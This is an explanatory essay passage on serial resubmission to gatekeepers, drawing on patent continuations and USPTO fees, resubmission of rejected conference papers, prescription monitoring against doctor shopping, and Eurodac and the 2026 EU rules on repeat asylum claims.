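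Continuations used to serve a different purpose, which was to delay a patent until competitors had built products it would cover. Until 1995, a US patent lasted 17 years from the date of grant, and the USPTO kept applications secret until the grant. An applicant could wait by abandoning one application after another and filing a continuation each time. Before the law changed, up to 90% of patents from continuations had no surviving parent application.

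The 1995 reform made patents expire 20 years after the original filing date, so delay now shortened the time a patent was in force. The share with no surviving parent soon fell below 20%. From 2000, the USPTO also had to publish most applications after 18 months. Neither reform limited the number of attempts, but together they removed much of the reward for this kind of delay. The number of continuing applications also fell sharply, but later recovered as applicants found other uses for them.

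### How refiling can make the office more lenient

Being able to file again may help applicants even on their first attempt. Frakes and Wasserman argue that an overloaded patent office has a reason to grant doubtful applications, because a rejected applicant is likely to file again.

Fees fund the USPTO, but it charges less to examine an application than the examination costs. In 2011 the average examination cost about $3,600, and a large company paid $1,090. A request for continued examination cost the office an estimated $1,696 and brought in $810, so each extra round lost nearly $900. Granting the patent instead ended the rounds and brought in issue and maintenance fees.

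If this affected decisions, the office should have granted patents more readily when money was short, especially in fields where rejected applicants often refile. Frakes and Wasserman tested this prediction with 4.7 million applications in 37 technology groups from roughly two decades. They compared fields with many repeat filings, such as software and medical devices, with fields that had few, such as furniture and clothing. They also estimated how well the office's fees could cover its workload each year.

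In the early 1990s, when the patent office's finances were improving, the gap in grant rates between fields with many repeat filings and fields with few stayed about the same. The finances worsened from the middle of the decade. Between 1994 and 1995 the gap widened by about 11 percentage points in favor of the fields with many repeat filings, and by 2008 it was about 16 points wider than in 1991. Examiners also allowed more claims per patent in those fields, and the rate of repeat filing there fell relative to the other fields.

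The 1995 change in patent terms may explain some of the initial jump. Applicants no longer gained by abandoning an application and starting again, so more of them would have let the first one become a patent. This would have raised grant rates and reduced continuations in exactly the fields that had used them most, even if examiners hadn't become more lenient.

The reform doesn't easily explain why the gap kept widening as the office's finances got worse. The effect was also stronger in fields with more experienced examiners, who have less time per application and more freedom to approve one without a supervisor. Workload pressure probably made the office more generous, but the reform makes it hard to say by how much.

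If the prospect of further attempts makes examiners more lenient, unlimited retries give applicants more attempts and also raise the chance of success on each one, which the earlier calculation treated as fixed. Screening would then be weaker even for applicants who apply only once.

### The attempt to cap repeat filings

In August 2007 the USPTO issued a rule limiting repeat filings. An applicant could file two continuations and one request for continued examination without giving a reason. To file more, the applicant had to show why they couldn't have submitted the new amendment, argument or evidence earlier. The rule resembled the bars on second habeas applications, but it allowed a few repeat filings before requiring a justification.

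The rule never took effect. An inventor, Triantafyllos Tafas, challenged it, and a federal court in Virginia blocked it just before it was due to start, then ruled against the USPTO in 2008. In 2009 an appeals panel decided that the office could make procedural rules of this kind, but that the limit on continuations conflicted with the patent statute.

The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's decision. The USPTO withdrew the whole package in October 2009, before the court could rule, and the court dismissed the appeal as moot. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that it is still unclear whether the office could impose a cap itself or would need Congress to change the law.

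### Charging for repeat and late applications

The USPTO has clearer authority over fees, which Congress has let it set since 2011. Under the schedule that took effect on January 19, 2025, a first request for continued examination costs a large company $1,500, up from $1,360, according to Dickinson Wright's *2025 Patent Filing Costs Rise*. Second and later requests cost $2,860 each, up from $2,000. The office had proposed an even higher fee for third and later requests but dropped that proposal, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *New Patent Fee Increases Set to Take Effect in Early January*.

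The schedule also added surcharges for late continuing applications. USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) bases them on the time since the earliest filing date the new application claims from its family.

| Time since that application | Full fee | Small businesses and similar applicants | Applicants with the deepest discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years or less | None | None | None |
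| More than six, up to nine years | $2,700 | $1,080 | $540 |
| More than nine years | $4,000 | $1,600 | $800 |

The surcharges were mainly meant to raise revenue. Patent owners pay periodic maintenance fees, the last of which is $8,280, and these fees subsidize examination. A patent from a late continuation may expire before some of them are due. The USPTO first proposed charging applicants after three years and again after seven. After objections from its advisory committee and the public, it moved the thresholds to five and eight years, and then to six and nine.

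The surcharge on continuing applications limits delay more than repetition, because an applicant can file ten continuations in the first six years without paying it but owes $2,700 for a single one filed in the seventh. If applicants filed as they did in 2022, only 19.7% of continuing applications would incur a surcharge. It also falls harder on biotechnology, where development and examination take longer, according to National Law Review's *New Continuation Fee Among 2025 USPTO Changes Impacting Biotech* (2025).

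The evidence so far is mostly about timing. Stites & Harbison's *USPTO's New Continuation Fees Prompt Strategic Shifts and Raise Pendency Concerns* reports a significant increase in filings before the new fees began. Another law firm's newsletter, Day Pitney's *Avoid New USPTO Fees* (2025), advises applicants to file before the six-year mark. The rush shows that applicants noticed the fees, but some may have filed applications they would later have decided against without the deadline.

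Higher fees for continued examination limit repeat attempts more directly, but they probably do little to deter applicants with valuable inventions. If a patent is worth $100,000, paying $2,860 for another attempt makes sense whenever the chance of success is above about 3%, ignoring legal costs. Applicants with less valuable inventions, including some with good claims, will give up sooner.

Fees can also affect the office's behavior. Frakes and Wasserman recommend charging the full cost of repeat examinations, so that the office can afford to reject an applicant who will return. For large companies, the new fee for later requests may nearly cover that cost. The office's cost for a full examination rose from about $3,600 in 2011 to $6,165 in 2023, and if the cost of continued examination rose in proportion, it is now about $2,900. The fee for a first request is still only about half that,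 and smaller applicants get large discounts.

Making continuations wait longer would be another deterrent. National Law Review's *Delaying Examination of Continuing Applications Could Sabotage USPTO Goals* (2025) discusses a rumor that the office planned to examine continuations in order of their own filing dates instead of giving them priority. The article objects that an examiner who recently handled the parent application knows the technology and the prior art, but would have to relearn much of it after a two-year wait. The applicant might then benefit from arguing with someone who has forgotten the details.

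### Why applicants keep going

Applicants have several good reasons to file again. An inventor may not know at first which version of a product will work or sell. A start-up may need a quick, narrow patent to attract investors, and can seek broader protection once it understands its market. Examiners sometimes ask drug companies for data that didn't exist when the companies applied, and courts may change the law while an application is pending. Applicants file some divisional applications only because the examiner ordered them to split the original in two.

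Critics reply that this flexibility harms other people. Examiners who re-examine old inventions have less time for new ones. Competitors may design a product to avoid a patent's claims, and the owner may then write new claims to cover that product. In one example from Righi and colleagues, a company applied in 2006 for a patent on taking custom orders over the internet and received it in 2011. It obtained a continuation with broad claims in 2014 and then sued alleged infringers. The US Food and Drug Administration has also raised concerns that overlapping patents from continuations delay cheaper generic drugs.

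Righi and colleagues found that patents from continuing applications were more valuable to their owners than original patents. Owners renewed them more often and took more of them to court. Both sides can use this finding, since a patent may be valuable because it protects the inventor's real product or because it covers someone else's.

The critics' objection is strongest against claims written to cover a competitor's later product. A cap on the number of filings would be a crude fix, because one well-timed continuation can be enough to cover that product, while an honest biotechnology company may need several. There is a better case for limiting repeated requests for the same rejected claim, provided that an applicant who was right the first time can get a hearing from someone else.

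Applicants can already appeal a rejection to the USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board. In March 2026 the board fully upheld the examiner in 60.3% of its decisions and fully reversed the examiner in 31.4%, according to USPTO's *Appeal Statistics* (2026). Applicants choose which rejections to appeal, so examiners are probably wrong less often than the reversal rate. But an applicant who has nothing to amend and disagrees with the examiner may do better before the board than by asking the same examiner again.

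## Authors who resubmit rejected papers to new reviewers

Patent applicants who file again usually go back to the same examiner, but a researcher can send a rejected paper to another journal or conference. Different people will normally review it there, and they may not know it was rejected.

Authors have more trouble choosing a lenient reviewer, even though many journals ask them to suggest names. Pessoa and Pressé (2022), in *How many submissions does it take to discover friendly suggested reviewers?*, simulated an author who suggests three names at a time from a pool of ten and sees only how many of the reviews are positive. The author would need hundreds of submissions to work out which of the ten are friendly. Real authors may know the people they suggest, so they can do better than this, but most will find it easier to resubmit the paper and get new reviewers.

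### How often a second committee disagrees

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. In 2014 its organizers split the reviewers into two committees and sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, to both. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 of these papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43.

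*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 organizers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They copied 10% of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, who didn't know that another copy existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
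| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If both committees had accepted papers at random in 2021, they would have disagreed on 35% of the papers. They actually disagreed on fewer, so their judgment was better than chance, but each committee still rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

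The bottom row of the table shows the chances for an author who resubmits an unchanged paper once. In 2021 a paper had a 22.7% chance of acceptance before review, and a 14.9% chance after one committee had rejected it. Because the second committee is new, the chance falls only through what the rejection suggests about the paper, unlike in the earlier example of strict and lenient deciders, where a refusal was evidence about the decider. If every rejected author had resubmitted once to a similar committee, the share of papers accepted would have risen from 22.7% to 34.2%.

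In the 14.9% figure, 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews count as rejected by both committees. Excluding them raises the chance to 18%. Both figures are averages over hopeless papers and close calls. The organizers asked senior reviewers about papers the committees disagreed on, and 48% of the answers described a borderline paper.

Authors also behaved differently when they had two chances. NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw. Authors outside the experiment, with only one committee, withdrew after the first reviews at a 45% higher rate than those in it. Some authors in the experiment replied only to the more favorable set of reviews, which may have skewed the disagreement figures.

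Acceptance at a stricter conference would probably depend more on luck. In 2021 one committee marked 29 of the copied papers for special presentation and the other marked 25, but they agreed on only three. A conference that accepted only papers marked this way would reject most of them if it repeated the review process.

### Why reviewers disagree, and where rejected papers go

Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 review score into three parts:

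score = paper's quality + reviewer's general severity + reviewer's opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. *Noise* would call a reviewer's severity "level noise" and their particular opinion of a paper "pattern noise". Pattern noise had about five times the variance of level noise, so an author would gain more from finding a reviewer who likes this kind of paper than from finding a generous one.

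Cortes and Lawrence also searched for the 1,264 papers the conference had rejected. They found 427 in other publications, including 72 at AAAI, a large AI conference whose deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions. Authors who met that deadline had little time to revise, so many probably submitted nearly the same paper. Only 15 of the rejected papers appeared at a later NeurIPS.

Some of these rejections look like mistakes. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Review scores did not correlate significantly with later citations among accepted papers, and correlated only weakly (0.22) among rejected ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but these results suggest reviewers are better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking good ones.

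### When it pays to keep submitting

*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models an author who can submit the same paper to a prestigious conference repeatedly or take a sure option, such as posting it online or sending it to a conference that accepts everything.

The sure option is worth 1 to the author, and acceptance by the prestigious conference is worth V, which is more than 1. Each round of delay multiplies these values by η (eta), a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient authors. The conference accepts the paper in any one round with probability P, which rises with the paper's quality, q. The author knows q.

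Suppose the author submits once more and will take the sure option after another rejection. With probability P the author gains V − 1. With probability 1 − P the author loses 1 − η, because the sure option now comes a round later. Submitting is worthwhile when

P(V − 1) > (1 − P)(1 − η)

which rearranges to

P > (1 − η) / (V − η)

Zhang and colleagues write the right-hand side as 1/ρ, where ρ (rho) measures how attractive the conference is. Since the author already knows the paper's quality, they learn nothing new from a rejection and face the same choice in the next round. The author therefore either keeps submitting until the conference accepts the paper or never submits it. This is the earlier stopping condition, pV > c, where c is now the loss from delay.

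The value of persisting, W, gives the same threshold. The author receives V with probability P and otherwise is in the same position one round later, which is worth ηW, so W = PV + (1 − P)ηW. Solving for W gives PV / (1 − η(1 − P)), which is greater than 1 exactly when P is above the threshold.

### Why the announced standard isn't the real one

Suppose each paper gets one review, whose score equals the paper's quality plus a random error, and the conference accepts scores above τ (tau). If F(x) is the probability that the error is below x, then P = 1 − F(τ − q). Let θ (theta) be the quality at which the author is indifferent between submitting and taking the sure option. It satisfies

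1 − F(τ − θ) = 1/ρ

Every paper better than θ eventually gets in, and authors don't submit anything worse. Zhang and colleagues call the difference τ − θ the resubmission gap.

If V = 5 and η = 0.7, as in several of their examples, and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0.3/4.3, or 7%. The error exceeds 1.48 about 7% of the time, so the gap is 1.48. If the conference wants papers of quality 0 or better and accepts every score above 0, it will eventually accept papers as weak as −1.48. To keep them out, it has to require a score of 1.48, with the following results.

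| Paper's quality | Chance per submission | Average submissions until acceptance | Value of persisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.4% | 42 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 7.0% | 14 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.4 | 4.4 |

An author whose paper has quality −0.5 takes the sure option, which is worth more than resubmitting. A paper of quality 1 is well above the conference's standard, but reviewers reject it about twice on average before it gets in.

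If the conference lowered its bar to accept sooner the papers that will get in eventually, authors with weaker papers would start submitting and would persist in the same way. Faster decisions can have a similar effect. Raising η from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 7% to 2.4%, so authors with worse odds keep trying. More accurate reviews help both sides. Halving the standard deviation of the error would let the conference lower its bar to 0.74, and a paper of quality 1 would get in 70% of the time.

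Real authors don't know how good their papers are. At NeurIPS in 2021, the median author predicted about a 70% chance of acceptance, roughly three times the actual rate. An author who overestimates by that much will keep resubmitting until the true chance falls to about 2.3%, instead of stopping at 7%, unless they lower their estimate after being rejected. When Zhang and colleagues simulated uncertain authors who learn from their reviews, some with good papers gave up too.

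### What a conference gains by remembering

A conference could limit how many times each paper can be submitted. In the model, a cap doesn't change which papers authors submit at first, because each attempt involves the same choice. It reduces the reviewers' work, but with a limit of three, the conference in the table would permanently turn away about 32% of papers of quality 1. A cap is more useful where the bar is too low and weak papers are getting in because authors keep resubmitting them.

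Zhang and colleagues also simulated a conference that keeps a paper's earlier reviews and counts them equally with the new ones. In the simulation, each paper is either good or bad, authors and reviewers each judge it correctly 75% of the time, and authors can submit it up to five times. Compared with treating every submission as new, keeping the reviews reduced the workload but improved the quality of accepted papers only slightly. Zhang and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary.

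The best policies in these simulations were usually strict for the first two rounds and more lenient afterward. Early strictness discourages authors who doubt their papers, so those still submitting after several rejections tend to have good private reasons for confidence. This depends on authors being realistic about their papers' quality, and the NeurIPS survey gives some reason to doubt that they are. The simulations also assume that new reviewers judge a paper independently of the old reviews.

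### Trying journals in order

After a rejection, authors often try a less selective journal instead of an equally selective one. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithm Improves Peer Review Process* (Bartneck, Watt and colleagues, 2026) models a risk-averse author who can choose among journals with any acceptance chance p, where publication is worth 1/p. As in Weitzman's two-box example, the author should normally try the riskier option first, which here means the more selective journal. With the paper's settings for risk and patience, an author with three tries before a journal that accepts everything should choose journals with acceptance chances of about 28%, then 33%, then 44%.

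This makes sense for the author, but each journal has to find new reviewers for a paper that others have already assessed. Bartneck and colleagues propose a central service where authors submit each paper once and rank the journals they want. Three reviewers score the paper, every journal sees the scores, and a matching algorithm assigns papers to journals. In their simulation, all the journals rank papers by the same scores, so in effect the highest-scoring paper goes to its author's first choice, the next paper goes to its author's favorite among the journals that still have places, and so on.

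In a simulation of 12,500 researchers and 100 journals over a century, central matching reduced the number of reviews per published paper from 8.58 to 3.00 and the average delay from 405 days to 91, while papers fitted their journals equally well. Most of the reduction came from all the journals using one set of reviews. Under the present system, the average paper in the simulation needed about three submissions, each with three reviews.

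With a central service, authors would lose the chance to revise a paper and try another journal, as Bartneck and colleagues acknowledge. About 23% of papers ended up in the journal that accepts everything, compared with 17% under the present system. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that many of these papers would do better with three different reviewers, so a central service would need an appeal process.

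### Rules that link a resubmission to its past

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) reviews papers for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which decide separately what to accept. It allows resubmissions but links them to earlier reviews. According to its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, a resubmitted paper carries a link to its previous version, where the area chair (the person overseeing its reviews) can see who the original reviewers were. The area chair must check that the same reviewers have the paper again, unless the authors asked for new ones.

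The ACL originally proposed that the service usually return revised papers to the same reviewers. Under the 2025 instructions, returning reviewers were also supposed to assess how well the authors had answered the earlier criticism and avoid raising new issues. This protects authors who have fixed the problems reviewers raised, but makes it harder to act on a flaw that everyone missed the first time.

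Authors can still shop for reviewers to some extent, because they can request new ones after seeing their reviews. This lets them keep sympathetic reviewers and try to replace hostile ones, much as disability claimants could once refuse a video hearing after learning the judge's name. Because resubmissions are linked to the earlier version, this helps authors less than starting over with no record would. ACL Rolling Review planned to update its author guidelines after the August 2026 review cycle to match a new "sustainable reviewing policy", so these details may have changed.

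Other conferences have tried different ways of sharing a paper's history. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, describe several of them:

| Conference | What authors disclosed | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| AISTATS 2017 | Past rejections, if they chose to | Reviewers and senior committee members |
| EMNLP 2019 | Past submissions and changes, if they chose to | Senior committee members only |
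| IJCAI 2020 | Full earlier reviews, as a requirement | Reviewers, who found them placed before the paper |

In 2020, NeurIPS also required authors to declare what they had changed since a rejection. When disclosure is voluntary, authors with bad reviews have little reason to share them. The programming conference ICFP dropped its option to upload old reviews that same year because no author had used it the year before.

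### Telling reviewers about an earlier rejection

Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether authors are right to worry in a randomized experiment with 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's and junior PhD students at leading US universities. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished machine learning papers and thought they were only trying out to review for ICML, another major conference. For 65 of them, a checklist on the first page included a line about the paper's rejection from NeurIPS in 2019. The other 68 reviewed the same papers without that line.

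Reviewers who saw the line scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.30. The drop was clearest in their ratings of technical quality and was not statistically significant for originality. They were no less confident in their scores. Because reviewers were assigned at random to see the line or not, differences between the papers can't explain the result.

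Reviewers could reasonably expect slightly less of a previously rejected paper, since the 2021 experiment shows that such a paper is somewhat less likely to succeed with another committee. But reading the paper gives a reviewer better evidence than an unexplained rejection does. A second review is also less useful for correcting a mistake if the reviewer relies on the first decision.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how this could affect resubmissions. The reviewer-specific part of the 2014 scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a drop of 0.78 points is about 0.7 standard deviations. At a conference that accepts every score above 0, a paper of quality −1 has a 16% chance per submission, and its author keeps trying. If reviewers learn of the first rejection and lower the paper's score by 0.7 standard deviations, the chance falls to about 4.5%. This is below the 7%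 threshold, so the author gives up, as the conference would want.

At the conference whose threshold is 1.48, the same disclosure hurts papers that deserve to get in. A quality-0.5 paper's chance of acceptance falls from 16% to about 5%, so its author gives up after one rejection. A quality-1 paper's chance per submission falls from 32% to 12%, though its author keeps resubmitting. Disclosure therefore discourages some weak resubmissions, but it also makes an unlucky first decision more likely to stand.

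The effect may differ in size for experienced reviewers, whom the experiment didn't include. But at ICML in 2020, junior researchers who had volunteered made up about 35% of the reviewers, and every paper had at least one of them. The experiment's participants also saw only that NeurIPS had rejected the paper, not why. Seeing the full reviews might influence them more, or might help them see that the authors had fixed the problem.

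Earlier reviews can contain information that a new committee needs. In some cases where the 2021 committees disagreed, one had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. If the new committee can't see the old reviews, an author could resubmit the same faulty proof and hope nobody notices.

Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that organizers could hide a paper's history until reviewers have formed their own opinion. AISTATS did something similar in 2017. It automatically obtained reviews from some earlier conferences and showed them to senior committee members only after the initial reviewing. This delay keeps the new scores independent of the earlier rejection and still lets someone check whether the authors fixed the old problems.

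## Shared records against doctor shopping and repeated asylum claims

A doctor needs to see a patient's history before deciding whether to prescribe an opioid, because two prescriptions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A conference, by contrast, can hide a paper's history until reviewers have formed an opinion.

Opioids are strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. An American patient who wanted more opioids than one doctor would prescribe could describe the same pain to several doctors and fill each prescription at a different pharmacy. The doctors usually had no easy way to find out about the other prescriptions. Some of these patients took the drugs themselves, and others sold them.

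McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"*, linked 146.1 million opioid prescriptions from 2008 to individual patients. They estimated that an extreme group, 0.7% of buyers, whom they presumed to be doctor shoppers, had obtained an average of 32 prescriptions from ten prescribers.

Patients who doctor-shop keep looking after one doctor agrees to prescribe, because they want several prescriptions. Someone who visits 20 doctors and persuades half of them leaves with ten, whereas a plaintiff or an author needs only one favorable decision.

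### How a monitoring database works

US states responded with prescription drug monitoring programs. When pharmacists dispense a controlled substance, they report it to a state database, as Mitchell explains in an article for Texas A&M University. Doctors and pharmacists with access can then look up a patient's history. If it shows eight prescribers, they have reason to ask questions or refuse.

The United States has no national patient number, so these databases generally match records by details such as name, date of birth and address. They can split one patient's history in two if a name is misspelled, or combine the histories of two people with similar details.

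The database records the drugs patients obtained, but not the requests doctors refused. A patient refused by five doctors looks the same to the sixth as one who has never asked. The record therefore does little to stop someone from trying doctors until one writes a first prescription. It is much more useful against a patient who already has a prescription and wants another.

Early programs mainly served the police. Some states barred doctors from searching the database, and others let them look up current patients but not new ones. Some programs warned doctors about suspicious patients, but this was illegal in other states.

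### Letting doctors look and requiring them to

Few doctors used the databases when checking them was optional. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) reports that fewer than one in ten Florida physicians had created a login in the program's first year. Two years after Rhode Island opened its database, officials estimated that prescribers used it for 10% of prescriptions. When New York made checks mandatory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

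Buchmueller and Carey used these differences between states to measure whether checking the records matters. Their data covered a random 5% of people with Medicare drug coverage from 2007 to 2013, or about 950,000 people in each half-year. Seventeen states introduced an optional database in that period, and ten began requiring checks in at least some circumstances. Buchmueller and Carey compared the change in each group with the change over the same period in states that hadn't adopted that policy.

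The optional databases didn't reduce any of their measures of misuse. Mandatory checks had the following effects on people taking opioids.

| What patients did within six months | Change after checks became mandatory |
|---|---|
| Got opioids from five or more prescribers | −8% |
| Filled opioid prescriptions at five or more pharmacies | −16% |
| Made four or more visits as a new patient | −14% |
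| Refilled the same drug more than a week early | −6% |
| Suffered an opioid poisoning | No significant change |

The drop in new-patient visits suggests that patients made fewer attempts, because the count includes visits where the doctor refused to prescribe. The stopping condition pV > c predicts this when the chance of success, p, falls.

These are percentage reductions in a rare behavior. About 2.3% of opioid users got prescriptions from five or more prescribers in a half-year, so an 8% fall lowers the share to roughly 2.1%. The effects were larger among people who had met this definition of doctor shopping before, and the share of them using five or more pharmacies fell by a quarter.

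Before the requirement took effect, the states that required checks had mostly followed the same trends as other states, although pharmacy shopping may have started falling early. Some doctors probably began checking before they had to. Mandatory checks had no effect on the use of statins or antidepressants, which suggests that a general change in how doctors prescribed doesn't explain the results.

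Narrow requirements and access to out-of-state prescribers could explain why the effect wasn't larger. Oklahoma's requirement covered only methadone, and three other states required a check only if the doctor was already suspicious. Patients could also cross state lines, since state databases shared little or no information. Buchmueller and Carey compared how often patients got opioids and other drugs from out-of-state prescribers. The gap between the two grew by about a third of a standard deviation after checks became mandatory, although this result was only borderline significant.

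A patient can also avoid notice by finding one doctor who prescribes generously. A third of the patients who obtained more than seven months' supply of opioids in six months used a single prescriber. Their records would show a large quantity of drugs but not multiple prescribers, so linking records works better against people who try one decision-maker after another than against people who pick a favorable one at the start.

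Optional databases may work better elsewhere. *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation on Rates and Characteristics*, an Australian study of 6.8 million prescriptions, found that fewer patients saw multiple prescribers after a voluntary program began, compared with patients taking medicines that the program didn't monitor. But in 96% of the multiple-prescriber episodes, the prescribers worked at the same clinic. Many of those patients may have seen whichever doctor was available, so the number of prescribers is a rough measure of shopping.

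All US states now have a prescription database and most require prescribers to check it, according to *Prescription drug monitoring program use by opioid prescribers*, but they enforce the requirement unevenly. In Minnesota, for example, prescribers must search the database before writing most opioid prescriptions, but its administrators have limited authority to enforce this.

### Patients who can't get another prescription

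A patient who can no longer get opioids from a second doctor may stop taking them, get treatment for addiction, or buy drugs illegally. *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop*, a study of California's database, warns that patients refused by doctors may turn to riskier sources or more lethal opioids. It also notes that doctors have no clear guidance on caring for patients they identify as doctor shoppers, and that the label can add to stigma.

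The Medicare study can't show how often refusals lead to illegal drug use. Buchmueller and Carey didn't count heroin poisonings, which were too rare in their data to analyze separately. They suggest that people who misused prescriptions may have found other supplies, which would explain why poisonings from other opioids didn't fall. But two 2016 studies they cite linked stronger monitoring programs to fewer overdose deaths.

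They also looked for signs that mandatory checks deprived patients who needed opioids. Cancer patients suffered fewer poisonings and became more likely to receive large quantities, perhaps because a clean record reassured their doctors. But a doctor can verify cancer more easily than chronic back pain, so a patient with back pain and a suspicious-looking history may have more trouble convincing a new doctor.

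### Asylum claims in more than one country

Asylum seekers' chances of getting protection in Europe can differ greatly depending on which country decides their claim. The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) wants a claim to receive the same decision wherever a person files it. Its *Recognition Rates* gives the share of first decisions that granted refugee status or subsidiary protection (a status for people who face serious harm but don't qualify as refugees). These are some of the rates for the first half of 2026.

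| Applicants' nationality | A country with a low rate | A country with a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian | Germany, 7% | Italy, 90% |
| Ukrainian | Germany, 2% | Italy, 95% |
| Somali | Netherlands, 21% | Spain, 98% |
| Afghan | Belgium, 39% | Austria, 82% |
| Bangladeshi | Greece, under 1% | France, 12% |

The EUAA cautions that these gaps don't necessarily mean officials would decide the same case differently. People of one nationality may have different reasons for fleeing, and those who reach Italy may not resemble those who reach Germany. But the EUAA also lists national policies and case law among the causes, and an applicant can benefit from those differences by choosing where to apply. If a quarter of the gap for Somalis came from differences between the countries rather than between the applicants, applying in Spain instead of the Netherlands would raise a person's chance by 19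 percentage points.

To prevent this, European law makes one country responsible for each claim. Under the Dublin rules, which applied until June 2026, this was often the country where the person first entered the EU. If the person applied in another country, that country could ask the responsible one to take over the claim. Asylum seekers have other reasons to move on, such as relatives, work or a language they speak, so a second claim isn't always an attempt to find a more lenient official.

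### How Eurodac finds earlier claims

A country can't apply the Dublin rules unless it knows where an applicant has already been. European countries have checked this since 2003 with a shared fingerprint database, Eurodac. *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*, published by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the database, describes how 31 countries used it that year. They fingerprinted everyone aged 14 or over who applied for asylum, and Eurodac automatically compared the prints with those already stored. It kept asylum applicants' prints for ten years and those of people caught crossing the border irregularly for 18 months.

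Unlike an opioid database, Eurodac records the request, whether or not it succeeded. The 2025 records included the place and date of the application but not the reasons for any refusal, so officials who found an earlier application in another country had to get the rest from that country.

Countries sent Eurodac 686,054 sets of asylum applicants' fingerprints in 2025. These produced 210,471 matches with earlier asylum applications in another country and 125,372 with earlier ones in the same country. A person who has applied in three countries can produce several matches, so these figures don't mean that half the applicants had applied before. Some matches involved people who already had protection in one country and applied again in another.

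Finding an earlier claim often had little practical effect. Countries made 111,708 requests under the Dublin rules in 2025 but carried out only 16,620 transfers, according to Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe*. Eunews reports that about 61% of the requests countries received concerned people who had already applied elsewhere.

Responsibility for deciding a claim could also pass to the country where the asylum seeker was staying if a transfer didn't happen within six months, so the country that was supposed to take them back had little reason to cooperate. Courts sometimes stopped transfers too, and the EUAA notes that a main reason was evidence of serious problems getting housing and other basic support in the responsible country. An asylum seeker could therefore get a decision from a second country even though both countries knew about the first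 claim.

### The new rules of June 2026

The EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum began to apply on June 12, 2026. Its Asylum Procedure Regulation treats a new claim after a final refusal as a "subsequent application", whichever member state receives it. Officials fully examine such a claim only if the applicant brings new elements, such as evidence that makes protection significantly more likely. Enforcing this rule across the EU depends on member states being able to find each other's refusals.

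The Pact also makes it harder to change the responsible country by waiting. For applicants who abscond, the time limit for a transfer rises from 18 months to three years. The new Eurodac Regulation lowers the minimum age for taking fingerprints from 14 to six and adds facial images.

Other parts of the Pact change how countries examine first claims. Applicants whose nationality has an EU-wide recognition rate of 20% or less generally go through a faster procedure, according to the EUAA, though officials must still assess each person's case. Common rules might make countries' decisions more alike, which would reduce the benefit of choosing where to apply.

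Repeat claims have fallen since the new rules began to apply, but the rules may not be the reason. The monthly figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The Brussels Times reported them for March in *Asylum applications drop across EU, but repeat claims see sharp rise* and for June in *Asylum applications drop 29% in EU as demand shifts across borders* (2026), and the others are from Eurostat's *Asylum applications in August 2026* (2026). The 2025 figures for March and June in this table are calculated from the percentage changes in those reports.

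| Month | Repeat applicants in 2025 | Repeat applicants in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | About 7,900 | 10,075 | +28% |
| June | About 8,700 | 5,900 | −32% |
| August | 14,235 | 5,335 | −63% |

The 63% drop in August from a year earlier is so large mainly because August 2025 was unusually high. Between June and August 2026, the number of repeat applicants fell by only about 10%. It had started falling before the rules took effect, from 10,075 in March to about 8,100 in May. First-time applications also fell between March and August, by 26%, though repeat claims fell more, by 47%.

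The figures also miss much of the shopping that the Pact is meant to prevent. The EUAA's *Applications* counts a claim as repeated only if the person applies again in the same country after a final decision, so it would leave out someone refused in Germany who then applied in France. The EUAA warns that new reporting requirements may make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. It is too early to say how much the Pact has reduced repeated claims, within one country or across several.

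### Second requests with good reasons

The 2025 surge in repeat applications came largely from a change in the law. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that Afghan women face a general risk of persecution under the Taliban, and that their gender and nationality are enough to qualify them as refugees. Many Afghan women already living in Europe then applied again, including some who had a weaker form of protection and wanted the fuller rights of refugees. Repeat applications by Afghans quadrupled in 2025, and those from all nationalities rose by 39%, according to the EUAA's *Data on applications for international protection*.

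These women were right to apply again, but an official who saw only that they had applied before might have taken them for shoppers. A useful record therefore has to include the reasons for the earlier decision, or at least let the official find them. The reasons also matter if an earlier refusal makes officials less willing to believe an applicant, just as an earlier rejection made novice reviewers judge papers more harshly.

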